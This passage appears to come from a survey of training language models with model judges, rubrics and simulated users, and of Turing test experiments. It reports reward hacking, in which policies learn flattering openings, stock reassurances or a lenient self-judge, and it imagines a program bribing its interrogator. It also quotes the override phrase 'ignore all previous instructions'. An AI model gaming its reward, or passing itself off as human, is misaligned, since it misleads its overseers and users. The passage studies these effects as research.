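The Turing test is an easier case than the cases they argue about. An interrogator's verdict is a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense, because the interrogator has experienced the conversation. A rater who compares transcripts is more like an expert judging a recipe by reading it. A program that can only type for five minutes also has few ways to interfere with its judge. It could still offer the interrogator money for a favourable verdict, and if the reward depended only on the verdict, the program would be rewarded when the bribe worked.

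## Replacing the human judge and the human partner with models

The interrogator in a Turing test keeps the conversation going and gives the verdict. Language models can now do both in training. If a model partner and a model judge together process 5,000 tokens in a five-minute conversation, matching AlphaGo's 1.28 million games of self-play would take 6.4 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $0.50 per million tokens, that would cost $3,200, compared with the $1.6 million estimated earlier for human interrogators. The drawback is that the reward no longer comes from a person's reaction.

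### Feedback from models

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022) made the idea of a model judge widely known in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful replies, so they wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, the model answered a provocative request, criticised its answer against one principle, and rewrote it. It then learned to imitate the rewritten answers.

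In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced some of the human comparisons in RLHF, though people still supplied those for helpfulness. Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than similarly helpful ones trained on human labels. With too much training, however, it began to add stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for.

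Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and model feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. People preferred summaries by a policy trained on model feedback to those of an imitation policy 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a policy trained on human feedback. Replacing the human judge therefore made very little difference in this task. But summaries are fairly easy to judge, because everything the judge needs is in the original text and the summary.

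### Where a program can check the answer

In mathematics and programming, developers often need neither a human nor a model as judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that was first trained only to predict text, then rewarded for correct final answers and for following a prescribed format. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 16 to over 70 per cent. For programming problems, the reward came from running the model's code on test cases.

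Verifiable rewards work well here because an answer's correctness doesn't depend on who reads it. Flattery and confident wording can't make a wrong number correct, so the policy has few ways to raise its score without solving the problem. The checker also remains accurate as the policy changes, which a learned judge may not. Verma contrasts teaching taste with a learned judge and teaching judgement with a program.

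Open conversation has no reference answer to check a reply against, since a question like "How was your weekend?" has countless natural answers. A program can count words or spelling mistakes, but a policy could get both counts right and still sound like a machine.

Even in mathematics, checking an answer sometimes requires a model judge. Aggarwal and colleagues studied problems whose answers are matrices, equations or similar objects, which often have several equivalent forms. They collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94 per cent of them.

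Many ordinary requests include some requirements that can be checked. Someone may ask for a short letter that mentions a date and does not apologise. No program can score the whole letter, but a judge can consider each requirement separately.

### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned such requirements into a reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for marking an answer. Their method has four steps:

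1. For each prompt, a strong language model writes between 7 and 20 criteria. It works from a reference answer by an expert or a stronger model, and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The policy writes several answers to the prompt.
3. A judge model decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. A program combines these decisions into one reward per answer, and GRPO updates the policy.

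If *c*ⱼ is 1 when an answer meets criterion *j* and 0 when it does not, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark, which worked better overall. On a set of medical questions, their best method scored about 30 per cent higher, in relative terms, than training with a judge without a rubric. A language model graded this test too, but it used criteria written by physicians.

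The same method could reward a model for sounding like a particular person. Imagine Ruth, a widowed school cook from Hull who has a dog and sends short messages. A friend of hers, or a model that has read her old messages, writes four criteria. When the interrogator asks about her weekend, the policy produces three candidates:

- Reply 1 is "took the dog to the beach. rained all day".
- Reply 2 is "I had a wonderful weekend! I took my dog to the beach. Would you like some ideas for yours?"
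- Reply 3 is "went to the beach with my husband. rained all day".

| Criterion | Weight | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the facts of Ruth's life | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has at most 12 words | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses no capital letters | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does not offer help like an assistant | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

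The rubric correctly ranks the first reply highest, but it gives two-thirds of the full reward to a reply that mentions a living husband. An interrogator who knew that Ruth was a widow would identify the machine at once. The developer could fix this by giving no reward to any reply that fails an essential criterion.

A harder problem is that "not much, you?" meets all four criteria and would fit many other questions, so the policy could earn full marks by saying almost nothing. If the developer adds a criterion requiring a personal detail in every reply, the policy may mention the dog every time. The conversation as a whole would then not sound like Ruth, even though each message would on its own.

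### How a checklist affects the judge's errors

Splitting a judgement into parts can make an unreliable judge more useful. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on requests with requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. During training, a language model answered yes or no to each item on a checklist, and the reward was the share of items it accepted. The researchers used the program only to measure the results.

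They first measured the judge's errors. When a judge with 20 billion parameters assessed a whole response at once, it accepted only 47.7 per cent of the responses that met every requirement, and 33.8 per cent of those that did not. When it assessed requirements one at a time, it accepted 87.3 per cent of those the response had met and 28.3 per cent of those it had not. Some of its rejections of whole responses may have been reasonable. For example, the program would accept *1984* in a list of science fiction books, but a judge might reject it as political fiction.

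These figures show the advantage of a checklist for a request with three requirements. With a single verdict, a perfect response has an expected reward of 0.48 and a faulty one 0.34. Since each verdict is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is nearly 0.5, which hides most of the difference. With a checklist, a perfect response expects 0.87 and a response that misses one requirement expects

(2 × 0.873 + 0.283) / 3 ≈ 0.68

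If the judge's errors on the three items are independent, the standard deviation is only about 0.2. The gap between the two responses is then about one standard deviation, up from less than a third of one.

Dash and colleagues prove that the average of *K* independent yes-or-no judgements has a variance of at most 1/(4*K*). A longer checklist therefore reduces noise, but much less if the judge tends to make the same mistake on every item. Partial credit also changes the goal, because a response that fails the request can still earn most of the reward. They show that a checklist is sure to help with faulty responses only when the reduction in noise outweighs this bias.

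They trained a model with about 7 billion parameters and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions. Its score rose from 73.9 to 84.2 per cent with the 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0 per cent with a 120-billion-parameter one. Training directly on the program's verdicts gave 88.9 per cent. The program measured all these scores, so the gains do not depend on any model's judgement. The checklist mattered less with the stronger judge. Training on single verdicts instead gave 85.6 per cent with that judge and 80.8 per cent with the weaker one.

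The quality of the criteria also made a large difference. The table shows scores from a separate set of shorter training runs.

| Source of the checklist | 20-billion judge | 120-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

With the weaker judge, a better checklist made a difference of up to 11 points. Nobody has a list of the true requirements for sounding human, so a developer would have to rely on something like the first two rows. Dash and colleagues also warn that subjective tasks may not break down into separate pass-or-fail items.

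### Results on open-ended requests

Aggarwal and colleagues tested model judges on chat and mathematics. They used a language model that reasons in writing before giving a score, rather than a reward model that outputs only a number. For chat, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters judged its own replies. It compared every pair of replies to the same prompt in both orders, to reduce any bias towards the first or second position, and each reply's average score became its reward.

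On AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, this raised the model's length-adjusted win rate from 37.5 to 43.9 per cent. Two conventional reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, gave rates of 38.0 and 43.0 per cent. On the creative writing prompts of another test, Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 6.9 to 14.7 per cent, but one of the conventional reward models gave a slightly higher rate of 15.8 per cent. GPT-4o graded the first test and GPT-4.1 the second, so these results reflect the judgments of other models rather than those of people.

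The mathematics results are more reliable because the answers are numbers. For mathematics, the researchers also trained a larger judge *on-policy*, meaning that it was trained on answers from the same policy it would later score. A stronger model had labelled those answers correct or incorrect, and the judge received a reward whenever its verdict matched the label.

| Judge used to train the 1.7-billion policy | Average score in five competitions |
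|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2% |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.1% |
| The policy's own starting model | 38.8% |
| 32-billion model, no special training | 41.9% |
| 32-billion model, trained on other models' answers | 40.4–41.1% |
| 32-billion model, trained on this policy's answers | 43.4% |

Training the judge on other models' answers made it better at judging those models, but it did not help the policy. This fits the earlier finding that a reward model has to be accurate on the outputs that training produces. The competitions are small, so differences of one or two points may be partly luck. Aggarwal and colleagues left on-policy training of a judge for chat to future work.

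A judge can also explain its verdicts. Turing argued that rewards and punishments alone give a pupil very little information, and written criticism gives much more. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses written criticism in a method called GOLF. The policy writes a group of replies, and a judge gives each one a reward and a critique. The policy then reads all its failed replies together with their critiques and writes improved versions. If every reply in the original group failed, the group would teach the policy nothing, so one successful improved version replaces a failed reply.

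Huang and colleagues trained two models with about 8 billion parameters on 7,500 prompts from real chats. The table shows average scores on five tests of chat, instruction following and creative writing.

| Training | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Judge's mark from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Comparison with a GPT-4o reply | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Mark based on a rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 |
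| Comparison plus critiques of single replies | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 |

GOLF had the highest average for both models. For Llama, its lead over the best alternative was about 9 points, but would be about 5 without the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval. Llama scored higher on creative writing with rubric rewards (68.1) than with GOLF (66.2).

A Qwen model provided the rewards and critiques during training, and GPT-4o graded all the tests. Grading with a different model guards against biases specific to the training judge, but not against biases the two models share. GOLF needed fewer than half as many steps to reach the final scores of training on comparisons alone, which is good evidence that critiques speed up learning. The study provides much weaker evidence that people would prefer the results.

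### A model as the conversation partner

All these methods score one reply at a time. To learn what a reply leads to, the policy needs a partner who responds to it. A recorded conversation cannot provide such a partner, because the person in it was answering somebody else.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) used a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person, in *CollabLLM*. They wanted an assistant that asks useful questions instead of guessing what the user needs. A clarifying question earns little if a judge scores it by itself, since it does not yet solve anything. The researchers therefore let the simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation several times from each candidate reply *a*, and averaged the results:

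reward(*s*, *a*) = average of *R*(*c*) over sampled continuations *c*

Here *s* is the conversation so far and *R* scores the continued conversation for success at the task, brevity and interactivity. This is the sampling method for estimating a value, with a model in place of the 100 interrogators. In the Turing test, this method could show whether a claim to have grown up in Lisbon is still believable after the next few questions, without taking up a person's time.

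On average, CollabLLM did 18.5 per cent better than the comparison systems at its tasks, which included editing documents, and model judges rated it 46.3 per cent higher for interactivity. When 201 people worked with the assistant, their satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher and they spent 10.4 per cent less time. These results are stronger evidence than the model judges' ratings, because the policy had learned with a simulated user and still did better with real ones. However, the people judged how useful the assistant was, not whether it seemed human.

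In 2017, developers had to rely much more on people. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, an entry in Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for spoken chatbots. MILABOT had 22 programs that proposed replies, and reinforcement learning trained only the policy that chose among them. Crowd workers gave about 200,000 scores to candidate replies, and a network learned to predict these scores. Amazon's customers also talked to the system and rated whole conversations from 1 to 5.

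The developers compared several selection policies on these customers. The best averaged 3.15, compared with 2.92 across all the semi-final teams. They had trained it in a simple simulator that picked the user's next line from recorded conversations, with the predicted crowd scores as rewards. These lines came from real people but matched the current conversation only in broad features such as the user's mood. A modern simulated user can respond to the exact reply it receives, but a model generates its lines.

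The comparison also shows that simulated users can lack the unpredictability of real ones. MILABOT's customers could become bored, change the subject or hang up for reasons nobody had anticipated. A simulated user does so only if its developers programmed it to or it learned to from its training data.

### Training models to play people

Assistants that play the user tend to be too cooperative. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict what users wrote in real conversations with assistants, then had GPT-4o solve programming and mathematics problems for simulated users. GPT-4o succeeded 74.6 per cent of the time when an ordinary assistant model played the user, but only 57.4 per cent when the specially trained model did. The paper also found that better assistants were worse at playing the user. UserLM-2.0, which also learned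 to fool a discriminator, continued this work.

Models that simulate people also drift out of character. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. They used a model to judge whether each line was consistent with the character's description, whether it was consistent with the character's earlier lines, and whether the character gave the same answers to questions at different points. They compared these measures with human annotations, then used consistency as a reward to train models that played a patient, a student and a chat partner. The training reduced inconsistency by more than 55 per cent.

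This would help with one of Meena's weaknesses, contradicting its own life story, which makes a machine easy to identify. But that figure comes from the model judge, and consistency is only part of seeming human. A character can avoid contradictions by just repeating her own description, and real people misremember things or change their minds.

For the Turing test, the simulated person would also have to play the interrogator. Conversations between users and assistants are poor training data for this role, because the users know they are talking to a machine and want its help, whereas an interrogator wants to expose it. If the simulated interrogator asks only polite questions about hobbies, the policy will learn to answer those and may fail when a person tries something else. Transcripts of real Turing tests would be better data, but there are far fewer of them.

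### The circularity objection

A model judge can reward only the kinds of human-likeness it can detect, just as a discriminator given only the length of a reply can reward only a human-like length. Critics can therefore object that the method is circular, since the machine learns to sound human according to another machine.

Suppose, for example, that a machine makes lists in 60 per cent of its conversations and, independently, agrees too readily in 50 per cent. If interrogators say "machine" whenever either habit appears, it passes 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of the time. The judge model detects only the lists. Training can remove them and raise the pass rate to 50 per cent, but the reward is then at its maximum and further training gives no improvement. If the policy instead avoids lists by agreeing more, so that it agrees too readily in 80 per cent of conversations, the pass rate falls back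 to 20 per cent while the reward stays at its maximum.

The objection therefore describes a limit on what training can achieve. The limit is lower when the judge and the policy share blind spots, which is likely if they come from the same model. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tend to rate their own text above other text that human readers consider equally good. A judge with this bias might reward the style that lets people recognize machine-written text.

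One reply is that judging is easier than producing. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The same may be true of models, but the evidence is mixed. In the mathematics experiments, a policy improved from 35.2 to 38.8 per cent with its own starting model as the judge. When Dash and colleagues did the same for checkable instructions, the score barely changed, from 73.9 per cent before training to 73.8 after. Aggarwal and colleagues found that special training barely improved the small model's judgement of its own answers but raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10 points.

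A judge may also have information that the policy lacks. In the mathematics experiments, the larger judge was 16 points more accurate when it was given the reference answer. For conversation, developers could give the judge a real person's reply to the same message, as Wang and colleagues did for their Turing reward. The judge can then compare the two replies instead of predicting what a human would say, though it can still miss a difference that a person would see.

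Developers can also compare the judge's verdicts with people's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The study tested judgements of which answer was better, so a judge of human-likeness would need a separate check.

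High agreement with human labels on a fixed test does not guarantee a useful reward, however. On the 168 disputed mathematics answers, one small judge agreed with human labels 83 per cent of the time. Training a policy with that judge lowered its average score on a range of tests from 13.3 to 9.5 per cent, while training with a judge that had 95 per cent agreement raised the average to 31.8 per cent. The disputed answers were unusually difficult, so the agreement figures are weak evidence of how well the judges assess ordinary ones. Developers therefore need to repeat the human check on the current policy's replies, especially those with the highest rewards.

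A policy can also game a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model's writing more expressive and less typical of AI. During training, the model learned to open with praise for the user's question and to announce how thorough its own answer was. Both tricks raised the judge's scores without improving the content. The developers added a rubric that penalised them. This works for tricks someone has spotted, but the policy can still find new ones.

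The worst case occurs when the judge changes along with the policy. Dash and colleagues trained one model, with a single set of weights, to write responses and to judge them. An update could then raise the reward by improving the responses or by making the judge more lenient. Within 400 steps, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the judge accepting almost everything.

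They prevented the collapse by also training the model as a judge, on labelled examples and on its own recent responses, and by penalising "yes" votes on responses that had failed the checklist. With eight votes per item, the score rose to 77.0 per cent. The remedy depended on examples with known correct labels, and people would have to supply those labels for human-likeness.

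## What Turing test experiments show

Experiments published in 2026 tested language models with human interrogators instead of model judges. In one, interrogators judged the machine, rather than the real person, to be human in almost three-quarters of games. In another, interrogators correctly identified the machine in 36 of 37 games.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party tests

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested two groups, 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. They first reported the results in 2025 and added a longer test for the 2026 publication.

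Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then chose the one they believed to be human and gave a reason. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length, so that instant replies would not reveal which one was the machine.

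The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple written rules. Each language model received a prompt telling it that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B also received a *persona*, a description of a character to play. The character was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine.

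| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. Interrogators who guessed at random would also produce that rate, so the researchers used ELIZA as a check. Interrogators identified it as a machine in about three-quarters of games, which shows that most of them were not simply guessing.

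Both models passed with the persona. The result for GPT-4.5 is strong because it won significantly more than half its games in both groups. The result for LLaMa is weaker because it won 49 of its 108 games against students, which is compatible with a true rate of about 36 to 55 per cent. A sample of that size could miss a real difference from 50 per cent.

To find out whether five minutes was too short, the researchers ran a third test of 15-minute games with 205 new participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59.3 per cent of its games, LLaMa 55.6 per cent and ELIZA 16.8 per cent. Because both the model and the time limit changed, the results don't show whether GPT-4.5 would have done worse in longer games. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison. Its win rate on Prolific fell by 9 points, but the margin of error for that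 difference is about 11 points.

Interrogators rarely asked the kind of question Turing imagined. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they typed nonsense or gave commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", though few tried either. People who used chatbots often or knew more about language models were no better at identifying the machine.

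In an earlier two-party test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time. The three-party results are stronger evidence because interrogators could compare the machine directly with a person.

### A test closer to Turing's instructions

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) objected in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that every earlier test had departed from Turing's instructions. Turing set no time limit for the game itself, and his standard was how often the man pretending to be a woman misled the interrogator, not 50 per cent.

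The researchers therefore ran both games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. In 37 games, the interrogator had to tell a man from a woman, and in another 37, a person from a machine. The contestants and the interrogator sat in separate rooms and could take as long as they liked. Turing had said that interrogators should not be experts on machines, so the researchers kept people from the computer science and philosophy departments out of the games with a machine.

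Men misled the interrogator in 21 of 37 games, or 57 per cent. The machine, GPT-4-Turbo, did so only once. It clearly failed by Turing's own standard and would also have failed by the 50 per cent standard.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes, but their data give this little support. Games with the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, but four ended within five minutes, and the interrogator was right in all four. They found no significant effect of duration on accuracy, although with only one mistake in 37 games, such an analysis can show very little. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games are better evidence on this point, and two language models passed in them.

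The choice of model and prompt is a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is older than every language model Jones and Bergen tested. Its prompt described a student at the university but included instructions to answer "in formal language", in no more than two sentences, and with frequent grammatical errors. It would be odd for a student to chat in formal sentences full of mistakes. The prompt also included an instruction to wait before answering, which a language model cannot do by itself. Unless the software added a pause, the replies would have arrived suspiciously fast.

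Jones and Bergen instead chose their persona after it did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The two results are compatible, since an older model failed with an untested prompt and newer models passed with a tested one. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models, but they tested only one. Nobody has yet tested GPT-4.5 or a later model with the San Diego persona in a game that has no time limit and uses the man-and-woman game as the standard.

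### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to do worse in Finnish than in English. Models are trained on far less Finnish text than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In May 2026, they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 36 people recruited through Tampere University.

Each participant was an interrogator and a witness at the same time. The interrogator sent one question to both witnesses, saw the two answers together, and chose the one they judged to be human. After at least three questions, the interrogator gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes.

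Seventeen final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong, and 3 were too uncertain to count either way. Segersven and Henttonen measure accuracy by the *identification ratio*:

(correct − wrong) / all verdicts = (17 − 16)/36 ≈ 0.03

A ratio of 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect identification. The model therefore passed, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction, but with only 36 verdicts the true ratio could be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36. The experiment also did not include a weak machine like ELIZA to check that these interrogators could recognise one. The prompt helped the model by including the length of the human witness's answer and an instruction to write about as much.

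The interrogators' reasons are more informative than the overall score. They mentioned colloquial language in 23 rounds, always as a sign of a human writer. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. The model had been prompted to write casually, and it usually sounded more casual than the person did.

The table compares the main results. The last column shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

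| Test | Machine | Time | Games | Machine chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | Up to 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | GPT-5.2 with persona | No limit | 36 | 44%, with 8% undecided |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo as a formal student | No limit | 37 | 3% |

### Imitation, later training and the prompt

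These researchers prompted commercial assistants rather than training models, so imitation of human text, later training and the prompt could all have contributed to the results.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes further training through rounds of imitating selected answers and DPO, which Meta chose over more complicated reinforcement-learning algorithms. It also mentions training the models to follow instructions about tone and persona. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 names imitation of good answers and RLHF but gives few details. Neither document lists passing a Turing test as a goal, but OpenAI has published too little to rule out that some of its training rewarded human-like conversation.

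If DPO does not count as reinforcement learning, then a machine can win about half its games without reinforcement learning, as LLaMa did. GPT-4.5 did receive RLHF and won more often, but it differs from LLaMa in many other ways, so its higher win rate cannot be attributed to RLHF.

The prompt's effect is the only one the experiments measured directly, because Jones and Bergen tested the same model with and without the persona. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people.

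A few sentences of instructions cannot teach a model to chat, however, so the prompt evidently selects a way of writing that the model had already learned. The same persona would not help ELIZA, which cannot follow it. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did about equally well without the persona, but GPT-4.5 did 17 points better with it. This suggests that GPT-4.5 was better at acting on a detailed description, which could be because it had learned to imitate more text, because of its later training, or both.

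Jones and Bergen concluded that even capable models cannot easily work out for themselves which behaviour will seem human. The Finnish test qualifies this, because it showed that by 2026 a model could write a usable persona when asked. Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to the model and had it write the prompt. It proposed a Finn between 18 and 35 who writes briefly, forgets details, is sometimes evasive, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement.

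None of the experiments can separate the effect of imitation from that of later training. Assistant training may help a model follow the persona, but it may also hurt by giving the model an even, helpful manner that the persona has to suppress. One could measure the net effect with LLaMa, since Meta also released the base model. Testing both versions with and without the persona would require about 200 games per combination to detect a difference of 10 points. The total of 800 is fewer than the 1,023 games that Jones and Bergen analysed for their five-minute tests. The comparison would be imperfect because a base model does not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers would have to present the persona to it in another form, such as the opening of a transcript.

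### Why 73 per cent is odd

A perfect imitator would win half its games, but GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent. That is about seven standard errors above 50 per cent, so luck cannot explain it. The result also cannot mean that GPT-4.5 resembled people more closely than a perfect imitator would.

An ideal interrogator who knew how often people and the machine say each thing would never do worse than chance on average, because any rule that is right less than half the time can be reversed to give one that is right more than half the time. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 were right in 27 per cent of games, so they would have been right in 73 per cent if they had reversed every verdict. The conversations therefore contained a good deal of information about which witness was the machine, but the interrogators read it the wrong way round.

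They did so because they had false beliefs about people, machines or both. Jones and Bergen similarly conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. For example, some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

Jones and Bergen do not think that a win rate above 50 per cent counts as failure, because people also differ in how human they seem. Some people would win most of their games against other people, and a machine could be like one of them. They add that human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, since Turing's test depends on what interrogators conclude. But it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 was indistinguishable from the people in the experiment. Someone who had read a few dozen of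 its transcripts could have learned to recognise the character.

### What the verdicts would reward

A simple example shows what would happen if a developer used such verdicts for training. Suppose that people write casually in 40 per cent of games. When only one witness writes casually, interrogators choose that witness, and otherwise they guess. If the machine writes casually in a share *q* of games, its win rate is

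0.5 + 0.5 × (*q* − 0.4)

because it gains whenever it is casual and the person is not, and loses in the opposite case. The last column of the table shows its win rate after interrogators have learned that casual writing is more typical of the machine and begun to choose the other witness.

| Machine writes casually | Interrogators trust casual writing | Interrogators distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of games, like people | 50% | 50% |
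| 90% | 75% | 25% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% |

When interrogators are trusting, their verdicts reward the machine for writing casually in every game, although people do so in fewer than half of theirs. An optimal discriminator would instead push the machine towards writing casually in 40 per cent of games. Human verdicts therefore reward the machine for matching a stereotype, and more training makes it match more closely. This is the wrong target for a developer who wants to simulate people, for example to test an assistant on realistic users.

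The false belief may not last, which is a problem even for a developer who only wants to win. In the example, the trained machine's win rate falls from 80 to 20 per cent once interrogators become suspicious of casual writing. They might become suspicious just from reading about Turing tests in the news, and the machine would then need retraining on new verdicts.

Aiming for a win rate of exactly 50 per cent would not make a machine human-like either. Suppose that, in one-third of its games, the machine in the second row of the table also sends a message that immediately reveals it is a machine. Its win rate with trusting interrogators falls from 75 per cent to 0.75 × 2/3 = 50 per cent. This is the score of a perfect imitator, even though the machine gives itself away in these games and writes casually far too often.

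Something similar happened in the Finnish test. The identification ratio was −0.35 when interrogators judged by language, 0.14 when they judged by signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, and 0.29 when they looked for known weaknesses of language models. The overall ratio was close to zero because misleading and useful clues cancelled out. If Finnish interrogators stopped trusting colloquial language, the same model would probably do worse.

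### Attempts to train for human-likeness

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used live interrogators' verdicts as a training reward, though such work may exist unpublished or under another name. The most similar studies use Turing test transcripts or model judges, and involve people only to check the results.

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, started from Jones and Bergen's transcripts. After removing games with very short conversations, they had 557 games, in which interrogators had been right 54.6 per cent of the time. They turned the transcripts into a reward in four steps:

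1. GPT-5 read both conversations from each game, guessed which witness was human, and gave reasons.
2. The researchers grouped thousands of these reasons into 32 statements, such as "Keeps replies brief and casual without over-explaining".
3. GPT-5 rated how well each statement described each witness, on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. A simple statistical model learned how much weight to give each rating in order to predict which witnesses were really human.

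The resulting classifier was right about 77 per cent of the time on conversations it had not learned from, and it did almost as well with only 16 of the statements. This confirms that the transcripts contained clues that interrogators had missed or misread. Some of the weights also fit the idea that a machine can overdo its imitation of a person. Brief, casual replies and small typing errors counted as evidence that a witness was human, but slang and niche cultural references counted slightly against it. The machine's persona included slang and an interest in internet culture. The weights are only suggestive, because the statements overlap and each weight depends on the others.

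Hasan and colleagues fitted the score to the witnesses' true identities, not to the interrogators' verdicts. This choice makes a big difference because the two disagreed about 45 per cent of the time in these games. Fitting the score to identity pushes a model towards what people do, as a discriminator would, while fitting it to verdicts would push the model towards what interrogators expect people to do.

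To train on the score, the researchers had several models write dialogues for 1,800 invented medical patients. They formed 7,175 pairs in which one dialogue scored clearly higher, and used them to train seven models of 1 to 72 billion parameters with DPO. Scores rose for all seven, and larger models had no clear advantage. In a separate evaluation, people talked to two chatbots side by side and more often found the one trained this way human-like. This does not show how the model would do against a person. In the model that the researchers examined, training also reduced variation in several of the 16 traits, including the brief, casual style that carried the most weight.

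A small set of traits was probably necessary because there were so few verdicts to learn from. Jones and Bergen's three tests produced 1,419, the largest published set of three-party verdicts. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Those models judged the quality of answers and had to learn from complete texts, so the figure may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that 1,419 verdicts would be too few to train an ordinary reward model for conversation.

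Other researchers avoided this shortage by using model judges. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for human-like behaviour in which the original model scored the answers of the model being trained. Wang and colleagues, who trained simulated users with a Turing reward, also compared human and model judges. On most of their tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real user's reply at least as often as a majority vote of about six people did. A model judge can therefore be harder to fool than people, which makes it a better guide to real human behaviour but possibly a worse guide to what will convince an interrogator.

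The last variant involves no people. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to pass as a much stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The stronger model read each answer and estimated the probability that it had written it, and the reward was the logarithm of this probability. The paper describes Wang and colleagues' work as the first use of a Turing test variant as a reward in reinforcement learning, although Li and colleagues had trained a dialogue model against a discriminator on the same principle in 2017.

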